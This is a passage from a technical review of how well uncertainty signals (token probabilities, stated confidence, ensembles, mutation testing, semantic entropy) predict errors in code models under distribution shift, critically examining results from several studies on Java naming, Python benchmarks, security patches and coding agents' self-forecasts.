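In *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with CodeLlama-7B, Meta's open-weight code model from 2023. They had to fine-tune it first because it otherwise scored under 1.2% on both tasks. They used the same seven projects and created three levels of each type of shift, increasing in size.

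They measured the size of a step in two ways. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares how often each token t occurs in two sets of code:

KL = Σₜ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

One measure is 0 when the two sets have identical frequencies. The other is the cosine similarity between CodeLlama's internal representations of the sets, which falls as the sets become less similar.

The accuracy measure is F-1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the parts of a name. If the right name is "countLines" and the model predicts "count", precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F-1 is 67%. The scoring also accepts synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, so "stripes" can count as a match for "lines". The table shows the baseline's F-1 on held-out source code and at the largest step of each shift.

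| Shift | KL divergence | Cosine similarity | Token F-1 (%) | Name F-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later releases | 0.32 | 0.91 | 71.9 → 67.5 | 48.0 → 46.9 |
| Other authors | 0.66 | 0.81 | 73.7 → 71.4 | 50.9 → 44.5 |
| Another project | 1.99 | 0.74 | 68.1 → 64.8 | 53.6 → 46.8 |

Across projects and authors, CodeLlama's largest losses are well below the worst losses of the 2021 networks, though the measures and splits also differ. Across releases, however, CodeLlama's token score fell by about 6%, compared with under 3% for the 2021 token network. Within each type of shift, a larger step generally meant a lower F-1, but the grading works less well for comparing types. Later releases have the smallest divergence by both measures, yet they lowered the token score most, by 4.4 points, so token counts evidently don't capture everything that makes code hard to complete.

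Averaging over several networks or runs also improved the answers a little. At the largest time shift, the ensemble scored 70.6% on tokens against the baseline's 67.5%, the biggest gain in any of the three graded shifts. Temperature scaling can't improve the answers because it never changes the top one.

Temperature scaling, dropout and mutation testing reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) most. The ensemble reduced it slightly, and Dissector did no better than the baseline.

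Dissector had the highest AUROC for finding mistakes under shift. The ensemble also did well, and its AUROC fell relatively little as the shifts grew. Mutation testing sometimes did worse than the plain top probability. Every method's AUROC was lower at the largest shift than on unshifted code. The Brier scores are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues define lower scores as better and credit Dissector with low values, but they also cite lower values at the largest shift as evidence of decline. Some of the methods' scores, such as the share of mutated copies of the model that change their answer, aren't probabilities, so AUROC is the safer guide here.

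Li and colleagues also tested abstention by withholding the most uncertain answers and computing the F-1 of the rest. Every method beat the baseline. The ensemble and Dissector did best, while mutation testing was only slightly better than the top probability. For tokens, withholding enough answers brought the F-1 close to 100%. For method names, it reached about 80% on code from the source distribution and stayed below 70% at the largest shift, no matter how many answers the system withheld.

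These curves make the scores look better than they would in real use. Withholding the worst-scoring 20% of the target answers means setting the cut-off on the target data, so the curves test how well the scores rank answers, not how well a cut-off chosen in advance would work.

### Spotting unfamiliar code is not spotting mistakes

Both studies also used the scores to detect unfamiliar code by distinguishing functions in the target set from those in the source set. The 2021 results were poor. Between releases, no method got above an AUROC of 0.55. The best result for any shift was 0.68, for dropout on the shift from Hibernate to Hadoop. Li, Chen and Yang report that detection improved as shifts grew, but their figures don't consistently show this. The naming network lost more accuracy moving from Presto to Elasticsearch than from Hibernate to Hadoop, yet dropout's AUROC was lower for the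 Presto shift, at 0.59.

In 2024 the team chose a more extreme case, which they call a paradigm shift. They fine-tuned CodeLlama on BigCloneEval, a tool for evaluating detectors of duplicated code, and tested it on Ruoyiplus, a system for managing the back end of business applications. The KL divergence was 3.44. On Ruoyiplus, the baseline's F-1 was 55.5% for tokens and 30.0% for names, and the ensemble's was 58.8% and 35.2%. These low scores may not be due only to the shift, since the model was fine-tuned on only about 15,700 functions, compared with at least 172,000 in the other experiments.

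The table shows how well each score detected unfamiliar code on this pair, alongside Li and colleagues' overall rating of how well it found mistakes under the graded shifts. Where they tried several versions of a score, the table gives the range.

| Method | Finding mistakes | Unfamiliar code, tokens (AUROC) | Unfamiliar code, names (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | Baseline | 0.70 | 0.60 |
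| Temperature scaling | Above baseline | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Above baseline | 0.69–0.73 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Deep ensemble | Among the best | 0.64–0.67 | 0.62–0.64 |
| Mutation testing | No better than baseline | 0.77–0.78 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Dissector | Among the best | 0.74–0.75 | 0.67–0.69 |

Mutation testing was the best of the five methods at detecting unfamiliar code and the worst at detecting mistakes. The ensemble showed nearly the opposite pattern, and on tokens it detected unfamiliar code less well than the baseline. The Brier scores for detecting unfamiliar code show the same difference. On tokens, mutation testing scored 0.175 to 0.193. The ensemble scored 0.243 to 0.258, no real improvement on the 0.25 that would come from stating a probability of one half for every function. The contrast also persists when the data are the same. On Ruoyiplus, abstaining by the mutation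 score raised the F-1 less than abstaining by the ensemble's or Dissector's score.

The two tasks differ because code can be unfamiliar but easy to complete, or familiar but hard. A loop counter is easy to complete even in a project the model has never seen, while three method names may suit the same body equally well in a familiar project. Li, Lu and colleagues make the same argument about image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). A network trained on cats and dogs can confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, and it can be unsure about an ordinary but ambiguous picture.

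The accuracies from 2021 show how much this matters. Imagine a detector that recognises unfamiliar functions without a single error, used to predict mistakes on an equal mix of source and target code. Its AUROC for mistakes is

½ + ½ · [P(unfamiliar | wrong) − P(unfamiliar | right)]

For method names in Presto and Elasticsearch, 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones come from the unfamiliar project, so the perfect detector reaches only 0.65. For the shift between the 2013 and 2021 releases, it reaches about 0.50. Detecting new code perfectly therefore does little to identify errors unless accuracy is much lower on that code.

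It is less clear why mutation testing did so badly on mistakes. The problem didn't appear in the original experiments on images. Wang, Dong and colleagues made copies of a network that classifies handwritten digits, altering 5% of the neurons in each. The label changed in 4% of the copies for digits the original network classified correctly and in 33% for digits it misclassified. Li and colleagues list a much higher ratio of 25% for shuffling CodeLlama's weights. Shuffling that much may change right answers as well as wrong ones, but they didn't test milder settings.

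A system could use both kinds of score. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an image classifier's answer only if the input's familiarity and the classifier's confidence each pass a separate threshold. Using both helped when the new images were very different from the old ones and added little when they were similar. Their evaluation counts every accepted unfamiliar image as an error, which makes sense when none of the available labels is right. For code, however, refusing all unfamiliar functions would throw away many good answers, since CodeLlama still had an F-1 of 65% on tokens from Elasticsearch.

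### What the scores cost

Li and colleagues timed each method on the same hardware. The baseline took 0.27 milliseconds per function. Temperature scaling took about twice as long and Dissector three times. The ensemble took 50 times as long, dropout 94 times and mutation testing, with its 100 damaged copies, 124 times.

These ratios mix one-time and recurring computing time. The ensemble's figure includes training its members, but only for one pass through the data. That pass took 3,162 seconds, and Li and colleagues trained for 100 passes, or about 88 hours. Once trained, five models should need about five times the computing time of one. The figure for dropout is also higher than expected, since ten runs per function should take roughly ten times as long as the baseline. The ranking of the fastest methods is more reliable. Dissector found mistakes as well as the ensemble did in a small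 fraction of the time, but its scores would need recalibrating before anyone could read them as probabilities.

### From tokens to programs

Both studies cover only Java, and CodeLlama-7B is now an old and small model. A larger limitation is that predicting a token differs from writing a program. Each answer in these studies is a choice from a fixed list, so the top probability refers directly to that answer, which isn't the case for a whole program. The studies also count a token that doesn't match the original as a mistake, even if the function would work just as well with it, whereas Campos and colleagues and others who study whole programs run tests. The AUROC values from 2021 and 2024 therefore can't predict results for generated programs. The separation between unfamiliarity and error is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on the length of the answer.

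These studies have an advantage over much of the later work because the researchers chose the training data for the task and could measure how far each target set was from it. They had the most control in the 2021 work, where they trained the networks from scratch on only the files they chose. CodeLlama came out in 2023, after all the project releases in its test sets, and its pre-training data may have included much of that public code, so for CodeLlama "unfamiliar" can only mean absent from the fine-tuning data.

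## Do token probabilities and stated confidence still track correctness on unfamiliar tasks?

A system can obtain token probabilities and stated confidence without labelled programs, but someone needs labels to decide what a score of 0.9 means and where to set the cut-off. Those decisions are based on the source tasks.

### Early measurements on lines, functions and repairs

In 2024, Spiess and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and Codex, and on the open-weight CodeGen2 with 16 billion parameters. The models filled in missing lines in 50 real Python projects, wrote whole functions and repaired one-line bugs. The average and the product of the token probabilities had ECEs ranging from 0.09 to 0.73. The table gives the ECE for GPT-3.5, counting code as correct if it passed the tests.

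| Task | Pass rate | Average token probability | Product of token probabilities | Written percentage | True or False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing lines | 33% | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| HumanEval functions | 65% | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| MBPP functions | 72% | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| One-line repairs | 19% | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Average token probability appears best calibrated on MBPP and worst on repairs, but it hardly changed between tasks. If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, adding the ECE to the pass rate gives an average confidence of between 0.79 and 0.92 in every row, while the pass rate varied from 19% to 72%. Stated confidence behaves in much the same way. A low ECE here mostly means that the model happened to pass about as many tasks as its usual confidence would suggest. On filling in missing lines, only 52% of the completions with an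 average token probability above 0.9 passed their tests.

Asking the model for its confidence did not reliably help. Before any rescaling, the best skill score of any signal was about 0.05, for True-or-False answers on a set of only 120 repairs. Spiess and colleagues then applied Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression from the score to the known outcomes. The mean ECE over all settings fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but the low skill scores of some signals indicate that they contained little information about correctness. On missing lines, the product of the token probabilities had skill scores of 0.07 to 0.09, while written percentages and True-or-False answers stayed at zero for all three models. GPT-3.5's True-or-False answers did better on functions, with skill scores of 0.14 and 0.11.

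The team got a larger improvement on missing lines by adding five earlier completions and their outcomes to GPT-3.5's prompt. When the examples resembled the new task, the skill score rose from −0.15 to 0.08, and to 0.15 after rescaling. Randomly chosen examples lowered it to −0.29, and rescaling only raised that to zero. The method therefore depends on having labelled completions for similar tasks, which are hard to get when the tasks are unfamiliar.

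Spiess and colleagues also tested a shift directly by fitting the rescaling on one task and using it on another. For GPT-3.5's True-or-False answers, the mean skill fell only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.12, when they moved the rescaling between the two sets of functions. For the product of token probabilities, when they fitted the rescaling on missing lines and used it on functions, the skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54.

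Multiplying token probabilities penalizes longer code, which probably explains much of this failure. If each token has a probability of 0.97, the product is 0.63 for a line of 15 tokens and 0.05 for a function of 100 tokens. A rescaling fitted on lines would give the function almost no chance of being correct, even though its tokens have the same individual probabilities as those in the line.

### Four open models on three benchmarks

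Rathnasuriya and Yang ran a broader comparison on newer, smaller models: the instruction-tuned versions of CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenCoder-8B. They computed 17 signals from the generated programs, including token probabilities, comparisons among up to ten samples and judgments from a separate model. Six more came from the prompt alone, before the model wrote any code. The table gives the AUROC of five of the 23 signals on HumanEval+ and then on MBPP+.

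| Signal | CodeLlama | DeepSeek-Coder | OpenCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.62 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.52 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Token entropy | 0.63 → 0.57 | 0.62 → 0.57 | 0.64 → 0.52 | 0.64 → 0.63 |
| Dependence of tokens on the prompt | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.59 → 0.51 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.55 |
| Judging model | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.51 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.51 → 0.52 |
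| Probability of the first token, before writing | 0.69 → 0.46 | 0.59 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.53 → 0.61 |

For each model and benchmark, the best of the 17 signals from generated programs scored between 0.60 and 0.70, but which signal was best varied. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the signal in the third row ranked first on HumanEval+ but only ninth on MBPP+, so a signal chosen on source tasks may not be the best one on new tasks.

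HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so an AUROC of 0.67 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.09. The exact ranking of the signals is therefore unreliable, and some of the changes between benchmarks are probably noise. The low maximum AUROC is better supported, because it holds for all four models on both benchmarks.

BigCodeBench's library tasks are a larger change. Rathnasuriya and Yang left BigCodeBench out of the AUROC comparison because some models passed so few of its tasks. They compared average token probabilities instead, and the order reversed in that comparison for CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder.

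For the other two models, the AUROC can be roughly estimated from the test statistics, assuming normally distributed scores. The estimates for DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder are about 0.61 and 0.60 on HumanEval+, and 0.53 and 0.52 on BigCodeBench. The approximation seems adequate, since it gives 0.57 and 0.52 on MBPP+, where the measured values were 0.57 and 0.51. For these two models, average token probability was a weak signal of correctness on short functions and almost useless on library tasks, even though the relationship did not reverse.

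Accepting only the programs with the highest average token probability raised the pass rate on MBPP+ for some models but not all. CodeLlama's pass rate rose from 46.0% for all programs to 65.8% for the top tenth, and Qwen2.5-Coder's rose from 65.9% to 80.0% for the top quarter. OpenCoder's pass rate was 71.2% for all programs, 71.1% for the top tenth and 67.4% for the top quarter.

On BigCodeBench, the same rule gave modest improvements for DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder but failed completely for CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. For each of those two models, none of the 114 programs in the top tenth of the 1,140 tasks passed. CodeLlama's top quarter, 285 programs, also contained no passing programs, while a random quarter would have included about 19 of its 75 passing programs.

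### Could malformed answers explain the reversal?

CodeLlama passed only 6.5% of BigCodeBench, even less than Qwen2.5-Coder, so the earlier suspicion about malformed answers applies to both models. Such answers might be text without a function, repeated lines or code that the evaluation script extracted incorrectly. Rathnasuriya and Yang don't report checking for them, but their figures for the least confident tenth of each program's tokens give a strong hint. The table shows these figures for BigCodeBench, with standard deviations in brackets.

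| Model | Passing programs, mean | Failing programs, mean | Failing programs, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.602 (0.094) | 0.730 (0.204) | 0.668 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.455 (0.122) | 0.574 (0.223) | 0.516 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.511 (0.080) | 0.498 (0.079) | 0.501 |
| OpenCoder | 0.580 (0.099) | 0.577 (0.095) | 0.572 |

For the two models with a reversal, the failures are about twice as spread out as the passes, and the failures' mean is well above their median. Neither is true of the other two models. On HumanEval+, CodeLlama's passes and failures have nearly the same spread, so the wider spread of failures is not a general feature of that model.

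A mixture of two groups would produce this pattern. Suppose 68% of CodeLlama's failures have the same distribution of confidence in their least certain tokens as its passing programs, and the other 32% have a confidence near 1 even in those tokens. The failures would then have a mean of 0.73, a standard deviation of 0.20 and a median of 0.66, almost exactly the reported figures. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a high-confidence group containing 27% of failures, with a confidence around 0.9, fits equally well. CodeLlama's high-confidence group would contain about 340 programs, enough to fill the top quarter by confidence and leave no passing programs in it.

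Ordinary code seldom has such consistently high token probabilities, because a programmer's choices of names and structure make some tokens hard to predict. The pattern is more typical of text that repeats itself or copies the prompt, where each token is easy to predict from the ones before. A faulty program that the model had memorised would look similar, so the pattern doesn't prove that the answers were malformed. Counting the outputs that fail to parse or lack the required function would largely settle whether they were.

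If the confident group consists of malformed text, a parser can easily remove it. The DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder results support the safer conclusion from BigCodeBench, that token probability becomes nearly uninformative. A deployed system that relied on token probabilities alone would still have accepted the confident failures, whatever their cause.

### Tuning, rescaling and permission to abstain

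A model update can shift token probabilities as much as a change of tasks. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+ before and after instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests. OpenCoder's failing programs had an average token probability of 0.869 before tuning and 0.922 after it. A cut-off of 0.90 would have rejected a failing program with the average probability before tuning, but accepted one after it. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.51.

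After tuning, DeepSeek-Coder also assigned higher probability to its failed programs, yet its AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57. The initial AUROC was below 0.5 because its more probable programs were slightly more likely to fail. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the improvement is probably real, but an AUROC of 0.57 is still a weak signal of correctness.

Rescaling helped even less than it had for GPT-3.5. The team fitted Platt scaling and a more flexible method, isotonic regression, on four fifths of each benchmark and tested them on the rest. For CodeLlama's average token probability on BigCodeBench, the Brier score fell from 0.856 to 0.061, but the skill score was 0.001, so the rescaled probabilities were barely better than the constant forecast. The highest skill score for any model, confidence measure or benchmark was 0.041, below the German weather service's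 minimum of 0.05.

These conditions favoured the rescaling, because it was fitted with labels from the same benchmark it was tested on. Platt scaling can also learn a falling curve, so it could have used the reversal to improve its estimates. Yet for the least confident tenth of tokens, where the reversal was strongest, its skill was only 0.017 for CodeLlama and 0.016 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

Sampling more programs helps with some tasks. When the team sampled 50 programs per model for each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks, CodeLlama produced no correct program for about 90 tasks, and the other three models produced none for between 45 and 57. Most tasks were solved either reliably or hardly ever, so samples after the first few add little. A system must also choose among the programs it samples.

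A more direct approach is to let the model decline. Rathnasuriya and Yang told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, warned of a high penalty for mistakes and let them answer "I don't know" without penalty. OpenCoder still answered incorrectly when asked for a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares, writing one that checks for a sum of two squares. Rathnasuriya and Yang describe the same tendency to answer incorrectly instead of declining in all four models, but they give no refusal rates, so readers cannot tell how often the instruction worked.

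On HumanEval+, the hidden states of failing programs from CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder spread over more directions than those of passing programs in many of the middle and later layers, a difference between passes and failures that the token probabilities did not show. This measure of spread can increase with the number of tokens, so some of the difference might come from failing programs being longer.

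### Rarer programming languages

Programming languages offer a natural test of stated confidence because models have seen far more Python than COBOL. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tests six models, from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The title refers to the idea in psychology that people with little skill overestimate themselves most. For each question, the models gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The paper measures overconfidence as the average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers.

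Models were most overconfident in languages they handled badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and better calibrated in Python and JavaScript. Overconfidence also rose with the rarity of the language, with a rank correlation of 0.797 using GitHub's list of the most used languages, and 0.683 and 0.741 using two other popularity rankings. The paper sometimes describes the correlated quantity as stated confidence instead of overconfidence, so it is not entirely clear what these numbers measure. The simplest interpretation is that accuracy falls more than stated confidence does in rare languages.

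The evidence for generated programs is much weaker. The paper repeats the analysis on code generation in eight languages and calls the effect "much weaker" there, but the correlations it lists are close, at 0.734 for code generation and 0.775 for multiple choice. Both measure how accuracy relates to the gap between two kinds of stated confidence, not the effect itself. The second kind comes from asking the model which of two questions it is more confident about. Both correlations are positive, and the accompanying text concludes that overestimation increases with performance, which is the opposite of the headline result.

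The multiple-choice results for languages and for models are also identical to the last digit. The row for models must be a mistake, because a rank correlation across six models cannot have a p-value below about 0.003, and the paper lists 0.00000002. The study supports the claim that models are overconfident when answering questions about rare languages, but it provides little basis for estimating the size of the effect when models write programs in those languages.

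### From isolated functions to repositories

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) measures stated confidence on two sets of tasks with a large distribution shift between them. The first set contains 100 self-contained Python tasks designed to invite insecure code. The second contains 125 real vulnerabilities in C, Java, PHP and Python projects, which the model has to patch. In both sets, an output counts as secure only if it passes the functional tests and resists an attack. After producing each output, the model states the probability that it is secure.

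The table shows the change from isolated functions to repositories. Adding the published secure rate and average overconfidence gives the average stated confidence.

| Model | Secure outputs | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% → 16% | 0.54 → 0.86 | 0.41 → 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% → 11% | 0.24 → 0.83 | 0.16 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (80B) | 6% → 7% | 0.26 → 0.79 | 0.24 → 0.73 |

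Calibration error tripled for Qwen3-Coder-Next, more than quadrupled for Gemini, and rose by 70% for GPT-4o-mini. The share of outputs that were insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 0.8 rose from 9–17% to 70–83%.

The error grew because the models' stated confidence rose while they produced secure outputs about as often as before, apart from a five-point drop for Gemini. Confidence probably rose because the prompt in the repository tasks names the vulnerability and the output is a patch meant to remove it. Such a patch may look secure simply because it addresses the named flaw. The isolated tasks lack this cue. The correction for a changed pass rate described earlier would do almost nothing here, since the pass rate hardly changed.

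Siddiq and colleagues attribute much of the increase to patches that broke the build. A project that doesn't compile can't pass, however good the patch's logic. They recomputed the ECE using only patches that built, and found that build failures accounted for 82% of the increase for GPT-4o-mini, 58% for Gemini and 45% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The ECE for these patches was still 4 to 27 points higher than on isolated functions.

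Those percentages are not fully reliable. The calculation uses different ECE values from the main comparison, such as 0.89 instead of 0.72 for Gemini on repositories. It also removes non-running code from only one side of the comparison. Many of the isolated programs failed their functional tests, and excluding those lowered the ECE for isolated programs by 31% to 39%. Comparing only working code on both sides would therefore leave more of the increase unexplained by build failures.

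On the isolated tasks, all three models' stated confidence was much better calibrated for security than for functional correctness. The ECE for functional correctness was 0.42 to 0.44 for Gemini, 0.55 to 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini and about 0.77 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Siddiq and colleagues suggest this is because an unsafe call is visible in the code, while a missing import or an unusual test environment is not. Token probabilities, available only for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, were even worse estimates of security, with an ECE of about 0.80.

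They also had each model try to repair isolated programs with a rescaled confidence below 0.5. The models could rarely fix the programs that the scores flagged, and at most 2.4% became secure. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next also broke about 70% of the programs that had worked before, and Gemini broke 7%.

### Coding agents forecasting their own success

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps before it submits a patch. Its token probabilities are spread over the whole session, so researchers mostly ask the agent to forecast whether it will succeed instead. Each study so far uses one set of repository tasks without separating familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones. The studies show how good the forecasts are on realistic work, but not how much worse they get when the tasks are unfamiliar.

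In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. For each model, one agent attempted the task and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the repository but not run code. It made one forecast from the task description, one after seeing the finished patch, and one after being told to look for bugs in the patch. The last three columns each give the average forecast and, after the comma, the AUROC.

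| Model | Solved | Before the attempt | After the attempt | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

Every forecast was too high, and all nine Brier scores were worse than the score from always stating the model's actual success rate. The ranking, measured by AUROC, was slightly worse for all three models after seeing the patch. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals are about ±0.13, so no single difference is reliable.

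Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the first forecast was a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Looking for bugs lowered the forecasts, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered them equally on successes and failures. Platt scaling that model's ordinary reviews corrected calibration more than the bug search did, bringing ECE to 0.01. Since the AUROC was only 0.58, the scaled scores were probably all close to the success rate again. For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell more on failing patches, which would help distinguish them from successful ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The bug search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary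 review.

Forecasts made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, and it fell slightly more on the tasks where Claude succeeded. A system that stopped the agent when its confidence dropped would have ended successful attempts as well as failing ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a different trend with an earlier set of models. They asked ten OpenAI and Claude models to forecast their success after every step on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they failed, so their AUROC improved at first and later fell below its starting value. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than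 after the first step. Models with extra reasoning did no better than those without.

The same team also tested whether experience corrects the forecasts. They offered each model nine BigCodeBench tasks in a row, chosen so that it could solve about half, with a dollar gained for each success and a dollar lost for each failure. The model saw the outcome of every task it accepted. All the models kept predicting success more than half of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to accept only about half of the tasks by the fifth offer, which raised its profits, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything. Sonnet became more cautious, but its AUROC did not improve, which means it got no better at distinguishing the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't.

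Later models misjudge their own work in different directions. *AgentTime* (2026) compares agents' estimates of their own scores with the results of hidden tests on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, often predicting around 80% whatever the result. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted scores in the mid-90s on several runs that earned less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points, and predicted 86% for two runs that earned 99.5% and 96.7%. Lowering every estimate by a fixed amount would help with GPT-5.6 Sol but make most of Opus 5's estimates worse.

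## Is agreement among sampled programs more robust?

Agreement signals compare several programs that the model writes for the same task, whereas token probabilities and stated confidence each apply to one program. The basic version, semantic entropy, groups programs that give identical outputs on the same inputs and computes the entropy of the groups' shares of the sample.

Suppose ten programs fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. With natural logarithms, the entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or about 0.90 nats. If all ten behaved differently, the entropy would be 2.30, the maximum. If all ten make the same mistake, they form a single group and the entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten were correct.

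*Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. A HumanEval problem asks for the even digits between two integers, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B kept writing programs that return even integers, such as 10 and 12. None of the programs passed, yet the uncertainty score was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The example in the prompt fits both readings. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model chose the wrong one because code for finding even integers is much more common in its training data.

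Shared errors are a particular concern under distribution shift. If an unfamiliar task resembles a common one, every sample may solve the common task instead, and the entropy will be low even though every program is wrong.

Semantic entropy is appealing because, unlike a probe or a rescaling, it does not depend on a relation fitted to labelled programs, which could fail to hold on new tasks. However, a threshold chosen on earlier tasks can still be wrong for new ones.

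### Deciding which programs behave alike

Running programs requires inputs and a safe place to run them, so some researchers compare the code without running it. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) first tried grouping programs with a standard tool from language research, a model that decides whether one passage implies another. This tool put all the programs into a single group for over 80% of the tasks in Python and SQL. For four of the five models they tested, the resulting entropy had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.53 in Python.

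Sampled programs were grouped together if Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that they would give the same output for every valid input. The entropy over these groups, called functional entropy, had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 on LiveCodeBench across five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5).

Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge by running some of the programs. In 93% to 97% of the groups it formed, all the programs gave matching results. It more often erred by separating equivalent programs, affecting 10% to 18% of them in Python and as many as 45% of correct queries in SQL. They call this error conservative because it only makes the system more cautious. The error could still matter under a shift. Because the judge separates correct SQL queries more often, a threshold chosen on Python would reject more of them.

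Sharma and David's symbolic execution needs neither inputs nor a judge. But when Wei and colleagues compared five ways of grouping programs for four models, entropy based on running the programs correlated most strongly with correctness, and symbolic execution did much worse. Their symbolic tool counted two programs as equivalent if it couldn't finish comparing them in 30 seconds. This happened often with complex programs, so moving to more complex tasks could lower the entropy without any real increase in agreement.

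### Measuring how much the programs disagree

Grouping treats two programs that differ on one input out of ten the same as two that differ on all ten. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* replaces this yes-or-no comparison with a distance dᵢⱼ, the share of inputs on which groups i and j give different results. (Crashes count as partial or full disagreement, depending on the errors.) It defines two scores:

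SDE = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of groups

DSDE = Σ pᵢ d₁ᵢ, summed over all groups except group 1

In the second formula, group 1 contains the program the user will see, so DSDE measures how much the other samples disagree with that program.

Suppose the user's program is in the largest of the earlier groups of 6, 3 and 1. If the group of 3 differs from it on one input in ten and the single program differs on every input, DSDE is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.13. If both differ on every input, DSDE is 0.40. The entropy is 0.90 in both cases.

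The paper illustrates the benefit with two LiveCodeBench tasks on which ten programs split into groups of 8 and 2. On one task, the groups differed on a tenth of the inputs, and the user's program was correct. On the other, the groups differed on every input, and the user's program was wrong. DSDE was 0.02 for the correct program and 0.80 for the wrong one. A factor of ten comes from distance, the share of inputs on which the groups differed. The remaining factor of four arises because the wrong program was in the smaller group, so eight of the ten samples disagreed with it.

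On LiveCodeBench, DSDE had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.5. These may not be four independent results, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini have the same AUROC to four decimal places despite pass rates of 31% and 49%. One of the comparison methods also has identical figures for these two models at every difficulty level.

Distance seems to add little to the ranking. In a test of different time limits with GPT-4o-mini, the paper includes an undefined score labelled "SE", which appears to be plain entropy over the same groups. At the standard time limit, the AUROC was 0.824 for SE, 0.826 for SDE and 0.844 for DSDE, so most of the small gain comes from DSDE's focus on the user's program. The paper's main comparison is with entropy over groups chosen by a language model, which reached 0.607. Bouchard and colleagues got 0.859 from the same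 kind of method with the same model and benchmark, so the low score is probably due to the particular judge or prompt.

Code-MUE also uses partial agreement. Ren and colleagues build a matrix of the share of inputs on which each pair of programs behaves identically, divide it by the number of programs, and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues. When the groups agree on no inputs, the eigenvalues equal the group shares, and the result is ordinary semantic entropy. Two equal groups that agree on nine inputs out of ten have eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, which lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.20. The final score is the entropy divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1.

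### Adding a second model

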